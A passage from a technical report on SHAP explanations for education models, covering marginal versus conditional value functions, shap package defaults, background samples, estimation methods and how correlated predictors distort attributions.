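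Sundararajan and Najmi regard credit for an unused variable as an error that could lead an auditor to accuse a fair model, while for Frye and colleagues the same credit can expose a proxy. They disagree about what a model is for the purpose of explaining it. If it is a formula defined for any inputs, two different formulas deserve different explanations, even if they make the same predictions for all real people or schools. If it is a set of predictions for people or schools that exist, those two formulas deserve the same explanation. A ministry needs the first view to prove that an admissions model does not use a banned variable, and the second to find out whether the model's predictions track that variable anyway.

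The conditional function has another advantage. If a model predicts as well as the predictors allow, its average prediction among cases with known values $x_S$ is the average *outcome* among those cases. The conditional SHAP values then describe how the predictors relate to the outcome, whichever such model is used. Frye and colleagues tested this with survey data on drug use. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on every possible subset of the ten answers, 1,024 in all, and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the single forest's conditional SHAP values but not with its marginal ones. Ten yes/no predictors are an easy case because many respondents share any given combination of answers, which is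 true of few education datasets.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, accept criticisms of both functions, although two of them had helped write the main argument for the marginal one. They propose filling in unknown predictors from the whole population, as the marginal function does, and then discarding combinations that fall outside a region of realistic cases. The model's behaviour on impossible schools then no longer affects the result. Correlations still affect it, though less than under the conditional function. In the school example, discarding rich schools with very poor resources lowers the average composition of the schools that remain, so the resources variable still gets some credit. The analyst also has to decide which combinations count as realistic.

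### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose that both functions are correct and that the choice should depend on the analyst's purpose. They describe marginal SHAP values as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data, and they support this with one experiment for each.

The experiment on the model used loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the predictors by SHAP value, set the top predictor to its average, then the next, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. Marginal values would therefore be more useful to an applicant who asks what drove a refusal. However, this result was almost inevitable,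 because the log odds of default in such a model are linear in the predictors, and a predictor's marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when it is set to its average.

In one study, researchers took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. The conditional ranking placed more of the 40 true genes near the top than the marginal ranking did. The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, sometimes including the gene that affects the response. The conditional function gives some credit to every gene in the group, including dropped genes and those with no influence. The ranking is therefore useful as a shortlist for laboratory tests, but much less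 useful as a list of causes. Education researchers could similarly use a conditional ranking of school variables to choose what to study more closely.

The marginal function did about as well as the conditional function on the same task once the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which tends to spread its coefficients over correlated predictors. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Changing the model can thus provide some of the benefit of changing the value function. The researchers note that they studied only linear models.

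This proposal settles what the two functions compute, but it is less help to the ministry's analyst, who fits a model to learn about students and then has to explain a chart drawn from that model. By the logic of the gene example, the analyst should use conditional values. But Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal function as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional one where the correlation is structural, for instance where one column is a function of another. School composition is an average of family background, so by their advice a study of school data would normally have to cover both.

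The dispute continues. Rozenfeld rejects the compromise. Jullum and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a paper on software for conditional SHAP values, regard marginal values as misleading when predictors depend strongly on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) deals only with the marginal one and notes that the most widely used packages do the same. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice "not a settled matter". Gnasso thinks the two functions target different quantities and neither is better in every case. That seems right, because the camps agree on the formulas but disagree about which quantity should be called an "explanation", and no experiment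 can decide that.

An analyst can at least check how much the choice of value function matters by computing SHAP values with both. If both functions rank the predictors in the same order, the choice doesn't affect the ranking. If the order changes, or a value changes sign, as the one for resources did for the ministry's student, the conclusions drawn from a single chart depend on which function the analyst chose.

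### What "interventional" refers to

Many papers and programs call marginal SHAP values "interventional", which in a policy ministry invites a serious misunderstanding. The word comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl on causality, where $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets a variable to *x*, as opposed to finding it at *x*. Janzing and colleagues show that the marginal value function equals the average prediction after such an intervention:

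$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The variables in this equation are the model's inputs. Janzing and colleagues formally distinguish the true characteristics of a person or thing from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The inputs cause the output because the computer calculates the output from them, and nobody needs to know how the true characteristics influence each other. Intervening on a school's composition in this sense means changing an input value, which doesn't move any students or trigger a funding formula.

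In their survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues prefer the term "marginal" because "interventional" is ambiguous. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) use the same notation for interventions on the real characteristics, not just on the model's inputs, and build assumptions about how those characteristics influence one another into the value function. They point out that marginal SHAP values can represent only direct effects, so a root cause that works through other variables gets too little credit.

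Another invented case shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose schools' average scores equal 10 points times composition plus 25 points times resources, where both numbers are true causal effects and the correlation between composition and resources is 0.8. An analyst who fits a linear model with composition alone will get the model from the running example, with a coefficient of 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 30, because composition also picks up part of the effect of resources. Leaving out resources reduces accuracy only slightly. If student scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, including resources would explain only about 2% more of the variance.

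For a school at −1 on both, the "interventional" SHAP value of resources is 0, but raising its resources by one standard deviation, with the same students, would raise its scores by 25 points. The SHAP value of composition is −30, but changing the intake alone by one unit would change scores by 10. The conditional values, −18 and −12, do not equal the policy effects either.

### Which question each function serves

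The marginal function shows how a fitted model uses its inputs, so it is normally the place to start when debugging a model or explaining a particular prediction to someone. Its values apply only to that model. In the invented case, the model without resources has marginal values of −30 for composition and 0 for resources, while a model with the true formula would have −10 and −25.

If the model is good, the conditional function comes closer to measuring how much knowing a variable helps to predict the outcome. In the same case, the conditional values for composition and resources are −16 and −19 under the true formula, but −18 and −12 under the model that leaves resources out, which reverses their order. Conditional values vary less between models than marginal values do, but they average the model's predictions, not students' scores, so anything the model has missed is also missing from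 them.

In the PISA figures, the gap associated with a shortage of digital resources shrinks from 13 points to 2 after allowing for socio-economic status. In a linear model that contains both variables, the marginal function would use the 2-point coefficient regardless of the order in which the variables are added. The conditional function would mix the two figures. It would credit the shortage with most of the 13 points when the shortage is added first, because a shortage is also a sign of poorer families, but with only the 2-point coefficient when it is added last.

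The minister's office asked what would happen to scores if schools had more money. Neither function gives the answer, because both depend only on the fitted model and the distribution of its inputs. In the invented case, the two numbers the office needs, 10 and 25, appear in neither chart.

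## What SHAP software computes by default

Few analysts write their own value function. Most use existing software, and its settings determine whether they get marginal values, conditional values, or the output of a third calculation, specific to tree models, that in general equals neither. Studies seldom report those settings, so readers often have to infer from the software and version which calculation produced a chart.

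### Defaults in the Python package

The Python package shap has a separate routine, called an explainer, for each type of model. The table shows how the four main explainers behave in version 0.52.0, released in May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026).

| Explainer | No background sample passed | Background sample passed | What a report should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Path-dependent values | Marginal values | Mode, background sample, unit of the output |
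| Linear | Does not run | Marginal values, or conditional ones on request | Which masker the analyst used |
| Kernel | Does not run | Marginal values, estimated by sampling | Background sample, number of model runs, limit on predictors |
| Deep (neural networks) | Does not run | Approximate marginal values | Background sample |

Tree ensembles are common in education research, so the tree explainer's default matters most. Since version 0.47 (March 2025), its `feature_perturbation` setting has defaulted to `auto`. According to the SHAP documentation, `auto` computes marginal values if the analyst passes a background sample and path-dependent values otherwise. Omitting the background sample, which is optional, can therefore change the ranking of predictors.

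Before version 0.47 the default was `interventional`, but analysts who passed no data got path-dependent values. An older study that reports "the default, interventional setting" may therefore have used either calculation. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) confirms that the marginal algorithm ran by default only when the analyst supplied a reference dataset. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* says that the most used packages compute marginal values, but this does not always hold for tree models. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, is path-dependent unless the analyst changes the mode.

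The linear explainer multiplies each coefficient by the predictor's distance from its background average, which gives the marginal SHAP value. To get conditional values, the analyst has to pass the `Impute` masker (maskers fill in unknown predictors). These conditional values assume that the predictors jointly follow a normal distribution, according to SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*. SHAP 0.52.0 added a warning for a singular covariance matrix, which occurs when one predictor is an exact combination of others, as ESCS is of its three parts.

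The kernel explainer works with any model, because it only needs to run the model on altered rows of data. It replaces unknown predictors with values from the background sample, without regard to the known ones, so its values are marginal. With 30 predictors it runs only a sample of 2,108 combinations by default, and a second run may give slightly different values. According to the SHAP documentation, since version 0.47 it also selects ten predictors for each prediction by default and gives the others zero. In the ministry's model, with a few dozen predictors, most would get zero for any one student. The selection uses a form of the Lasso, so one measure of family background may get the credit for several. An analyst with 30 predictors can keep them all by setting `l1_reg` to `num_features(30)`.

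SHAP's deep explainer also takes replacement values from a fixed background sample, whatever the known predictors are. Its documentation refers to "conditional expectations", but that wording comes from the original definition of SHAP, and the values are not conditional.

The unit also needs checking. SHAP values for an XGBoost or LightGBM classifier that predicts whether a student passes are in log odds by default. The tree explainer can give them in probabilities, but only in marginal mode with a background sample. For a model of test scores, a complete statement in a report might read: "We computed marginal SHAP values in score points with the tree explainer in shap 0.52.0, using interventional mode and a background sample of 1,000 students drawn in proportion to their sampling weights."

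### The path-dependent mode on a small tree

Path-dependent Tree SHAP needs no background sample because a fitted tree already stores the number of training cases that went down each branch. Suppose a tree is trained on 100 schools. It first splits them by composition, into 50 with a poorer intake and 50 with a better-off intake, and then splits only the poorer half by resources, with 40 schools on the low side and 10 on the high side. It predicts 420 for poorer schools with low resources, 460 for poorer schools with high resources, and 500 for all better-off schools. Of the better-off schools, 10 have low resources and 40 have high resources, but the tree does not use this difference.

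The average prediction is 464. To explain the prediction of 420 for a poorer school with low resources, the calculation needs a value for each set of known predictors:

1. If only composition is known, it follows the branch for poorer schools. Resources are unknown at the next split, so it takes both branches and weights them by the training counts, 40 and 10. The value is 0.8 × 420 + 0.2 × 460 = 428.
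2. If only resources are known, it takes both branches at the first split, weighted 50 and 50. On the poorer side it follows the branch for low resources and arrives at 420. On the other side it arrives at 500. The value is 460.
3. If both are known, it follows a single path to 420.

The first value, 428, is the correct conditional average, because four-fifths of poorer schools have low resources. The second, 460, is the marginal average. The correct conditional average is 436, because 40 of the 50 schools with low resources have a poorer intake. The calculation missed this because the split on composition comes before the split on resources, so its counts cover all schools rather than only those with low resources.

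A tree that split on resources first and then on composition within each half could make the same prediction for every school. Its path-dependent values would err in the opposite direction, as the last column shows.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, composition split first | Path-dependent, resources split first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with composition known | 440 | 428 | 428 | 440 |
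| Value with resources known | 460 | 436 | 460 | 436 |
| **SHAP value of composition** | **−32** | **−26** | **−38** | **−20** |
| **SHAP value of resources** | **−12** | **−18** | **−6** | **−24** |

Every column sums to −44, the difference between 420 and 464, so the usual check of the total cannot reveal the problem. When composition comes first, the path-dependent values are further from the conditional values than the marginal values are. When resources come first, the two predictors swap ranks.

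Several papers report that path-dependent Tree SHAP can give a predictor different values in trees that make the same predictions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function and look almost equally good by the usual criteria for choosing splits, yet the method ranks their two predictors differently. In an example in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a predictor's value is positive for one tree and negative for the other. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the "path dependency problem" and attributes it to the probabilities along each path, which implicitly treat the splitting variables as independent of the rest.

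In an ensemble, errors from differently built trees partly offset each other. If half the trees in a forest split first on composition and half on resources, the average in this example would be −29 and −15, midway between the marginal and conditional values. But the proportion of each kind of tree depends on settings that analysts tune for predictive accuracy, such as how many predictors the program considers at each split. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) acknowledges that Tree SHAP accounts for some of the dependence between predictors, but concludes from simulations that it can be highly inaccurate.

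Path-dependent values are useful for a quick look at a model, but they are a poor choice for a published ranking of correlated predictors because it is unclear what they measure. The tree explainer's `approximate` option is better left off because it considers only one ordering of the predictors and gives too much weight to the lower splits.

### What the prediction is compared with

Under the marginal function, the background sample supplies both the replacement values and the average prediction that SHAP uses as its baseline. Changing the sample therefore changes the comparison, even for the same student and model.

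The table uses the student from the earlier worked case (family background −1, composition −1, resources +1), whose prediction is 440. It compares this student with all students, students at schools with the same intake, and students at schools where the intake is one unit above average. The correlations between predictors are the same as before.

| Background sample | Average prediction | Family background | School composition | School resources |
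|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 482.4 | −20.0 | −28.2 | +5.8 |
| Schools with the same intake | 444.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Schools with a better-off intake | 520.8 | −30.0 | −56.4 | +5.6 |

Compared with the whole country, composition is the main reason for the low prediction. Compared with similar schools, its SHAP value is zero because every student in the comparison group has the same composition value. The contribution of family background is halved, since students at such schools tend to come from poorer families. The remaining 4-point gap reflects both a family somewhat poorer and resources somewhat better than is usual at these schools.

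A minister who asks why disadvantaged students score below the national average needs the first row. The second row suits comparisons among disadvantaged schools, such as finding where the model's predictions differ between schools with equally poor intakes. Neither row is more correct, but a chart that uses the second without naming its background could lead readers to think that composition is unimportant. A background of similar schools also shortens the bar for composition in a ranking, by design.

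Using a single reference case makes the comparison simpler but often arbitrary. In an example from Chen and colleagues that uses a row of zeros as the reference, a man's SHAP value for gender is 0 in a linear model that codes men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1. The marginal SHAP value avoids this problem by averaging over many real cases. For large problems, the kernel explainer's documentation suggests using a single reference row or a few cluster averages. In the ministry's model, a single row of averages would again shift the starting point from 482.4 to 480.

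The size of the sample also affects SHAP values. The developers of shap advise 100 to 1,000 rows for tree models, since computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Predictions in the ministry's model have a standard deviation of about 43 points, so the average prediction has a standard error of about 4.3 points over 100 random students and about 1.4 over 1,000. With 100 rows, random sampling typically shifts every student's value for composition by 3 points and for family background by 2, each in the same direction for all students.

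According to the SHAP documentation, the standard masker draws 100 rows at random from any larger background sample unless the analyst raises `max_samples`, so an analyst who passes 10,000 students may get only 100. Since version 0.52.0 the package has logged a message when this happens, but at a level that Python normally hides. It was unclear in 2024 whether the tree explainer did the same. A user reported that it always cut the background to 100 rows, but a maintainer, CloseChoice (2024), replied in *improve transparency concerning background samples* that it should not. The safe course is to build the masker with a higher limit, pass it to the explainer, and count the rows the explainer stored.

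Some programs select a background automatically if the analyst supplies none. Since version 0.7.0 (August 2024), the R package kernelshap has done this by drawing 200 rows at random from the cases to be explained, according to its release history on ModelOriented. An analyst who relies on this default to explain only students at disadvantaged schools will therefore compare them with one another, perhaps without realising it.

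Analysts can catch many of these problems by comparing the explainer's starting point, stored as `expected_value`, with the weighted average prediction for the intended comparison group. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the background is not the intended one. In path-dependent mode, the starting point comes from the training sample, which may include oversampled regions. In marginal mode, analysts can correct for oversampling by drawing background students with probabilities proportional to their sampling weights.

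### How programs estimate conditional values

The conditional function is harder to estimate than the marginal one because nobody directly observes how the unknown predictors are distributed for every set of known ones. The developers of the R package shapr warn in *The Kernel SHAP Method* that the ordinary kernel method may give "a completely wrong answer" when predictors are highly dependent. The answer is wrong as an estimate of conditional values, but it may still estimate marginal values well. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* keeps the kernel method's regression step but changes how it fills in the unknown predictors. The shapr package offers all of the methods below for filling them in.

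Selecting students who match on the known predictors works only when few predictors are known. In a survey of 10,000 students with independent predictors, about 2,000 students are within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average on one predictor, 390 on two, 77 on three, 15 on four and 3 on five. Correlation between predictors slows this decline somewhat. A wider band includes more students, but they resemble the target student less, and the estimate moves towards the marginal value. The empirical method softens the cut-off by giving closer students more weight, but it also has too few close matches when many predictors are known.

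The Gaussian method replaces matching with a formula. It assumes that the predictors jointly follow a normal distribution and estimates their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ from the training data. The expected values of the unknown predictors are then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{rest}} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

For the student above, if the only known value is a composition of −1, the formula gives an expected family background of −0.5 and expected resources of +0.4. The program draws many random combinations around those values, runs the model on each, and averages the predictions. The result is 444, which matches the table's average for schools with the same intake. The marginal function gives 450.

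Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, describe the normal distribution as the common choice for analysts who want to respect correlations, because estimating a less restricted distribution for many predictors takes a lot of modelling work. With 30 predictors, the Gaussian method estimates only 435 correlations and uses the same ones whichever predictors are known. It can also represent yes/no variables by simulating a normal variable and cutting it at a threshold.

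Spending per student is usually skewed, with a few schools far above the rest. The copula method handles this by converting each predictor to ranks, mapping the ranks to a normal distribution, applying the Gaussian formula, and converting back. It still assumes that the transformed predictors are jointly normal. In the earlier case where the poorest and richest schools have generous staffing and those in the middle do not, staffing and composition are dependent but uncorrelated. If the three groups are equally large and a model predicts 440 for the poorest schools and 500 for the others, the average prediction is 470 among generously staffed schools and 500 among the rest. Both the Gaussian and the copula method would estimate the same average for the two kinds of school.

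A tree-based method can detect such patterns. For each set of known predictors, it grows a tree that divides the training cases into groups with similar values on the unknown predictors. It then draws replacement values from the student's group. The method can handle categories such as school type, and the replacement values are combinations found in real cases. But the groups must be large enough to draw from, and each set of known predictors requires a separate tree.

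Regression methods estimate the conditional average without filling in any values. The analyst fits a second model to the first model's predictions, using only the known predictors as inputs. In the 100 schools, a regression of the predictions on resources alone returns 436 for low resources, the exact conditional value. This requires 1,022 separate regressions with 10 predictors and more than a million with 20. Analysts with many predictors therefore train one surrogate model on rows with random sets of predictors hidden. Taufiq and colleagues object that this surrogate is harder to train than the original model, since it has to predict well for every possible set of known predictors. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* explores a newer approach using pretrained networks that take a table of training rows as input and predict without refitting, which would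 remove the need to train a regression for each set.

Analysts can compare these methods on their own data without knowing the true conditional values. For schools with low resources, the conditional average is the single number with the smallest mean squared error against those schools' predictions. In the example, the conditional average of 436 has a mean squared error of 1,024, while the marginal value of 460 has 1,600. The shapr package averages this error over many sets of known predictors and reports it for each method. The method with the lowest error is the best of those tried, but analysts can't tell from this error how far its estimates are from the true values, because even perfect estimates leave some error.

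### Choosing a method

The tree explainer in marginal mode, with an explicit background sample, suits descriptions of how a fitted tree model uses its inputs. It is fast and exact for that sample, even with dozens of predictors. Conditional estimation takes more computation, so it is better reserved for studying the data rather than the model, or for checking a marginal ranking.

With up to about ten predictors, an analyst can estimate the conditional function for every subset of predictors and try several methods. With 20 or more, the analyst can sample the subsets, fit a single surrogate model, or group related predictors to reduce the number of units. The Gaussian method suits roughly bell-shaped indices, and the copula method suits skewed amounts such as spending. Tree-based or regression methods work better when the data mix numeric variables like these with categories. A category coded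 as several yes/no columns should be treated as one unit, because otherwise the calculation may create a school that is both public and private.

The relevant sample size for school variables is the number of schools, not the number of students. With 150 schools, only about six would lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average on both composition and resources if the two were independent. Methods that depend on close matches or many small groups will be unreliable with so few schools, and the Gaussian method's few assumptions may cause less error than the lack of data causes in the other methods. Comparing the methods' errors, like testing the model itself, requires schools that were not used in fitting.

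## How attributions go wrong when predictors are correlated

Correlated predictors can make a SHAP chart misleading even when the analyst has chosen the value function deliberately and supplied a suitable background sample. They distort SHAP values in several ways, and the analyst can test for each.

### Predictions for schools that hardly exist

The marginal function can create combinations of predictor values that are absent from the training data. Suppose school composition and resources correlate at 0.8, and one school's composition is two standard deviations below average. When the function fills in that school's resources, about 16% of the rows have resources more than one standard deviation above average. Fewer than one in 100,000 real schools with that composition are so well resourced. The model's predictions for these rows are guesswork, because the training data contain no such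 schools.

A simple case shows how the guesswork affects SHAP values. Suppose half of a country's schools have poor intakes and low resources and average 430 points, and the other half have better-off intakes and high resources and average 500. A tree can separate the two kinds of school perfectly by splitting on either intake or resources. The table gives the marginal SHAP values for a school with a poor intake and low resources.

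| Variable the trees split on | Prediction for a poor intake with high resources | SHAP value of composition | SHAP value of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition in every tree | 430 | −35 | 0 |
| Resources in every tree | 500 | 0 | −35 |
| Composition in half, resources in half | 465 | −17.5 | −17.5 |

The three models make the same predictions for every real school and differ only for hypothetical schools, but those differences determine which variable gets the attribution.

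Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this mechanism using permutation importance, an older measure that shuffles one column and records how much accuracy falls. Shuffling creates the same kind of unrealistic rows as the marginal function. In their example of a model with both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. In their simulation, the outcome was a known weighted sum of ten predictors, two of which correlated at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other predictors with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger. Linear regressions kept the right order. The inflated importance disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong. This matters for school variables because a survey contains few schools.

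Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found the same problem in SHAP values themselves. They fitted three models to 506 records of house prices in Boston. The most accurate, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of predictors, predicted 6.0 for a house with an actual value of 8.8. The property tax variable had a SHAP value of 448 for that house, although the average house in the data is worth about 22.5. The SHAP calculation had used filled-in rows for which the model predicted values as low as −1,000.

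Their neural network and random forest showed little of this effect, which seems to conflict with Hooker and Mentch's results. This is probably partly because a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a value as absurd as −1,000. In the table above, the mixed forest predicts a plausible 465 for a school that does not exist, but half the credit still moves to resources.

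Someone can also exploit these filled-in rows to hide discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on filled-in ones. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the attack with the records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a classifier that used only race for realistic cases. Marginal SHAP values ranked an irrelevant column first for more defendants than they ranked race first.

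To test for extrapolation, an analyst can generate filled-in rows the same way the explainer does, mix them with real rows, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier does little better than chance on schools it has not seen, the filled-in rows are realistic. If it is nearly always right, the SHAP values rest largely on unrealistic cases. However, the classifier can also flag unrealistic rows that do no harm, as in a linear model without interactions, where the marginal SHAP value is the coefficient times the predictor's distance from its average. Borgonovo and colleagues instead plot the model's predictions for the filled-in rows, which exposes implausible predictions like those for the house but would miss the forest's plausible prediction of 465. An analyst who finds many unrealistic rows can discard the worst of them, as Taufiq and colleagues propose, and see whether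 the ranking changes.

### Credit for variables the model ignores

The conditional function avoids unrealistic rows, but it can assign credit to a variable that the model does not use, as it did with resources in the school example. For individual schools, the unused variable can even rank first.

The formula for two correlated predictors shows when this happens. With a weight of 30 on composition (*C*), no weight on resources (*R*) and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional SHAP values are

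$$\phi_C = 30C - 12R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_R = 12R$$

The value for resources is larger in magnitude than the value for intake whenever *C* lies between 0 and 0.8*R*. In these schools, intake is on the same side of the average as resources, but closer to the average than expected from their resources. If both variables follow bell curves, the share of such schools is arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 30% for a correlation of 0.8 and 17% for 0.5. For a correlation of 0.85, the formula gives 32%. In a simulation by Taufiq and colleagues with that correlation, the unused variable ranked first in more than 30% of cases.

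Rankings based on accuracy can also give importance to an irrelevant predictor that is correlated with a relevant one. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) tested SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to a model's accuracy rather than to single predictions. The outcome depended on only one of two predictors, which had a correlation of 0.6, but SAGE still gave the other some importance. In theory, the irrelevant predictor's share is half the squared correlation, or 18% of the variance that the predictors explain.

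To check whether a model uses a variable, the analyst can shuffle the variable's column and rerun the model. If no prediction changes, the model ignores the variable, and any credit it receives comes from correlation. If the model does use the variable, the gap between its conditional and marginal SHAP values shows how much credit correlation has added or removed. Kumar and colleagues point out that path-dependent Tree SHAP cannot credit an unused variable, because the trees store no information about it.

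### Duplicates dilute credit

Suppose a model's prediction rises by 30 points for each unit of family background and by 20 for each unit of teaching time, which is independent of family background. For a student one unit below average on both, the SHAP values are −30 and −20. Now suppose the analyst enters family background twice, under two names. With the conditional value function, whichever copy is added first gets the full −30, and the other gets 0. Each copy is first in half of the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of −15. Teaching time keeps its −20 and moves to the top of the chart, although the student and the model's predictions are unchanged.

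Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a duplicate variable can also change the credit given to other variables. In the school example with a correlation of 0.8, a school one unit below average on both variables had conditional values of −18 for composition and −12 for resources. If the analyst lists composition twice, the values become −11 for each copy and −8 for resources. Resources get credit only when they are added before both copies of composition, in a third of the orders instead of half. The two copies sum to −22, not the original −18. Kumar and colleagues conclude that two fairness audits of the same function could give different results, depending on whether the auditor lists a variable that perfectly tracks a protected one.

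The number of survey questions on a theme can therefore affect its ranking. If a questionnaire measures family background with ten nearly identical items and teaching time with two, the model above gives conditional values of about −3 for each family item and −10 for each teaching item. Both teaching items rank above all ten family items, although family background accounts for 30 of the 50 points. Real questionnaire items overlap less than these, so the dilution is weaker.

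With marginal SHAP values, the split of credit between two identical copies of a predictor depends on how the model divided the weight between them. Weights of 30 and 0, 15 and 15, or 50 and −20 all give the same predictions. Of these, ridge regression would result in 15 and 15 because it penalises large squared coefficients, while a Lasso may keep only one copy.

Boosted trees tend to favour whichever correlated variable they use first, according to Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Boosting fits each tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. When the first tree splits on one of two near-duplicates, it removes part of the signal they share, and Caraker and colleagues argue that the remaining errors slightly favour the same variable in later trees. In simulations with groups of five correlated variables of equal true weight, the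 leading variable's share of the group's SHAP credit grew steadily as they added trees to a single model. The effect was modest for tuned models of ordinary size, where the spread of credit within a group was 16% of the group's average with independent variables and 24% with a correlation of 0.95. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that equal credit is a target they chose, since an unequal split is correct for a model that really uses only one of two near-duplicates. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes a proof that the Shapley values of two variables need not converge as the variables become indistinguishable.

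An analyst can look for dilution by counting the predictors in each theme. If themes with few predictors hold most of the top places, the analyst can sum each student's SHAP values within each theme, take the absolute value of each sum, and rank the themes by the average. With the conditional value function, these sums depend on how many copies of a predictor the model includes, so a better check is to refit the model with one index per theme and compare the rankings.

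### Values that exceed or oppose a variable's weight

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that when predictors are correlated, a variable's conditional SHAP value also depends on the values of the other predictors. By the formula above, 30*C* − 12*R*, the SHAP value of composition for schools with a composition of −1 falls from −18 to −42 as their resources rise from −1 to +1. In a beeswarm plot, dots of the same colour therefore spread widely along a row, even though the model has no interactions.

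*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated variables a positive value and the other a negative one. To address this, the paper drops the lower-ranked variable of each correlated pair unless it is among the ten highest-ranked variables. This shortens the list, but it relies on the SHAP ranking, which was itself in doubt.

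Opposite signs can also come from the fitted model, and then marginal values show them too. Suppose two measures of intake at 150 schools correlate at 0.98, and each has a true weight of 15 points. If schools' average scores vary by 30 points around the model's predictions, a linear regression estimates the sum of the two weights with a standard error of about 2.5 points, but each separate weight with a standard error of about 12. More than one in five such regressions would give one of the measures a negative weight. The marginal values would then correctly describe a formula in which a better-off intake, on that measure, lowers the prediction, but the negative sign would come from sampling noise and would not be a finding about schools.

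To check a suspicious sign, the analyst can raise the predictor slightly for that student, keep the others fixed, and see which way the prediction moves. If a below-average value has a positive SHAP value but raising it also raises the prediction, either correlation or a curve or interaction in the model is responsible. Recomputing the SHAP value with the marginal function separates the two. Even without correlation, the sign may not show which way a change would move the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets a SHAP value of +2, but raising *x* further would lower the prediction.

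### Recoding moves a variable up or down

Analysts often cut a continuous variable into bands before modelling, for instance by dividing family background into quarters. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on census data for 46,144 people in Virginia, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one person, age ranked first among the predictors, with a SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its band, without changing the model. Age's SHAP value fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

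When Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on ages grouped into bands, the rank of age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. The shift could be that large because each category of variables like occupation had its own column. On average, age received less credit when there were fewer bands. Merging categories can have a stronger effect. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's original decision. They warn that a company could choose its categories to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

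They did not study correlation separately, but it adds to the effect. Suppose scores rise by 30 points for each unit of family background and 28 for each unit of school composition, both variables are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.5. In a linear model, the mean absolute marginal SHAP values are 24 for family background and 22 for composition. Now suppose the analyst replaces family background with a yes/no variable, above or below the median, and refits the model. The value for family background falls to 21 and the value for composition rises to 28, so composition now ranks first. Its value rises because composition carries some of the information about family background that the cut removed. If the two variables were independent, the values would stay at 24 and 22.

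Analysts can easily test the effect of recoding by repeating the analysis with finer and coarser versions of the main variables. If the order of family background and composition depends on the number of bands, they should report that or keep the continuous scale. They can also fix the categories before seeing any SHAP values, so they aren't tempted to pick a version with a convenient ranking.

### What counts as the true ranking

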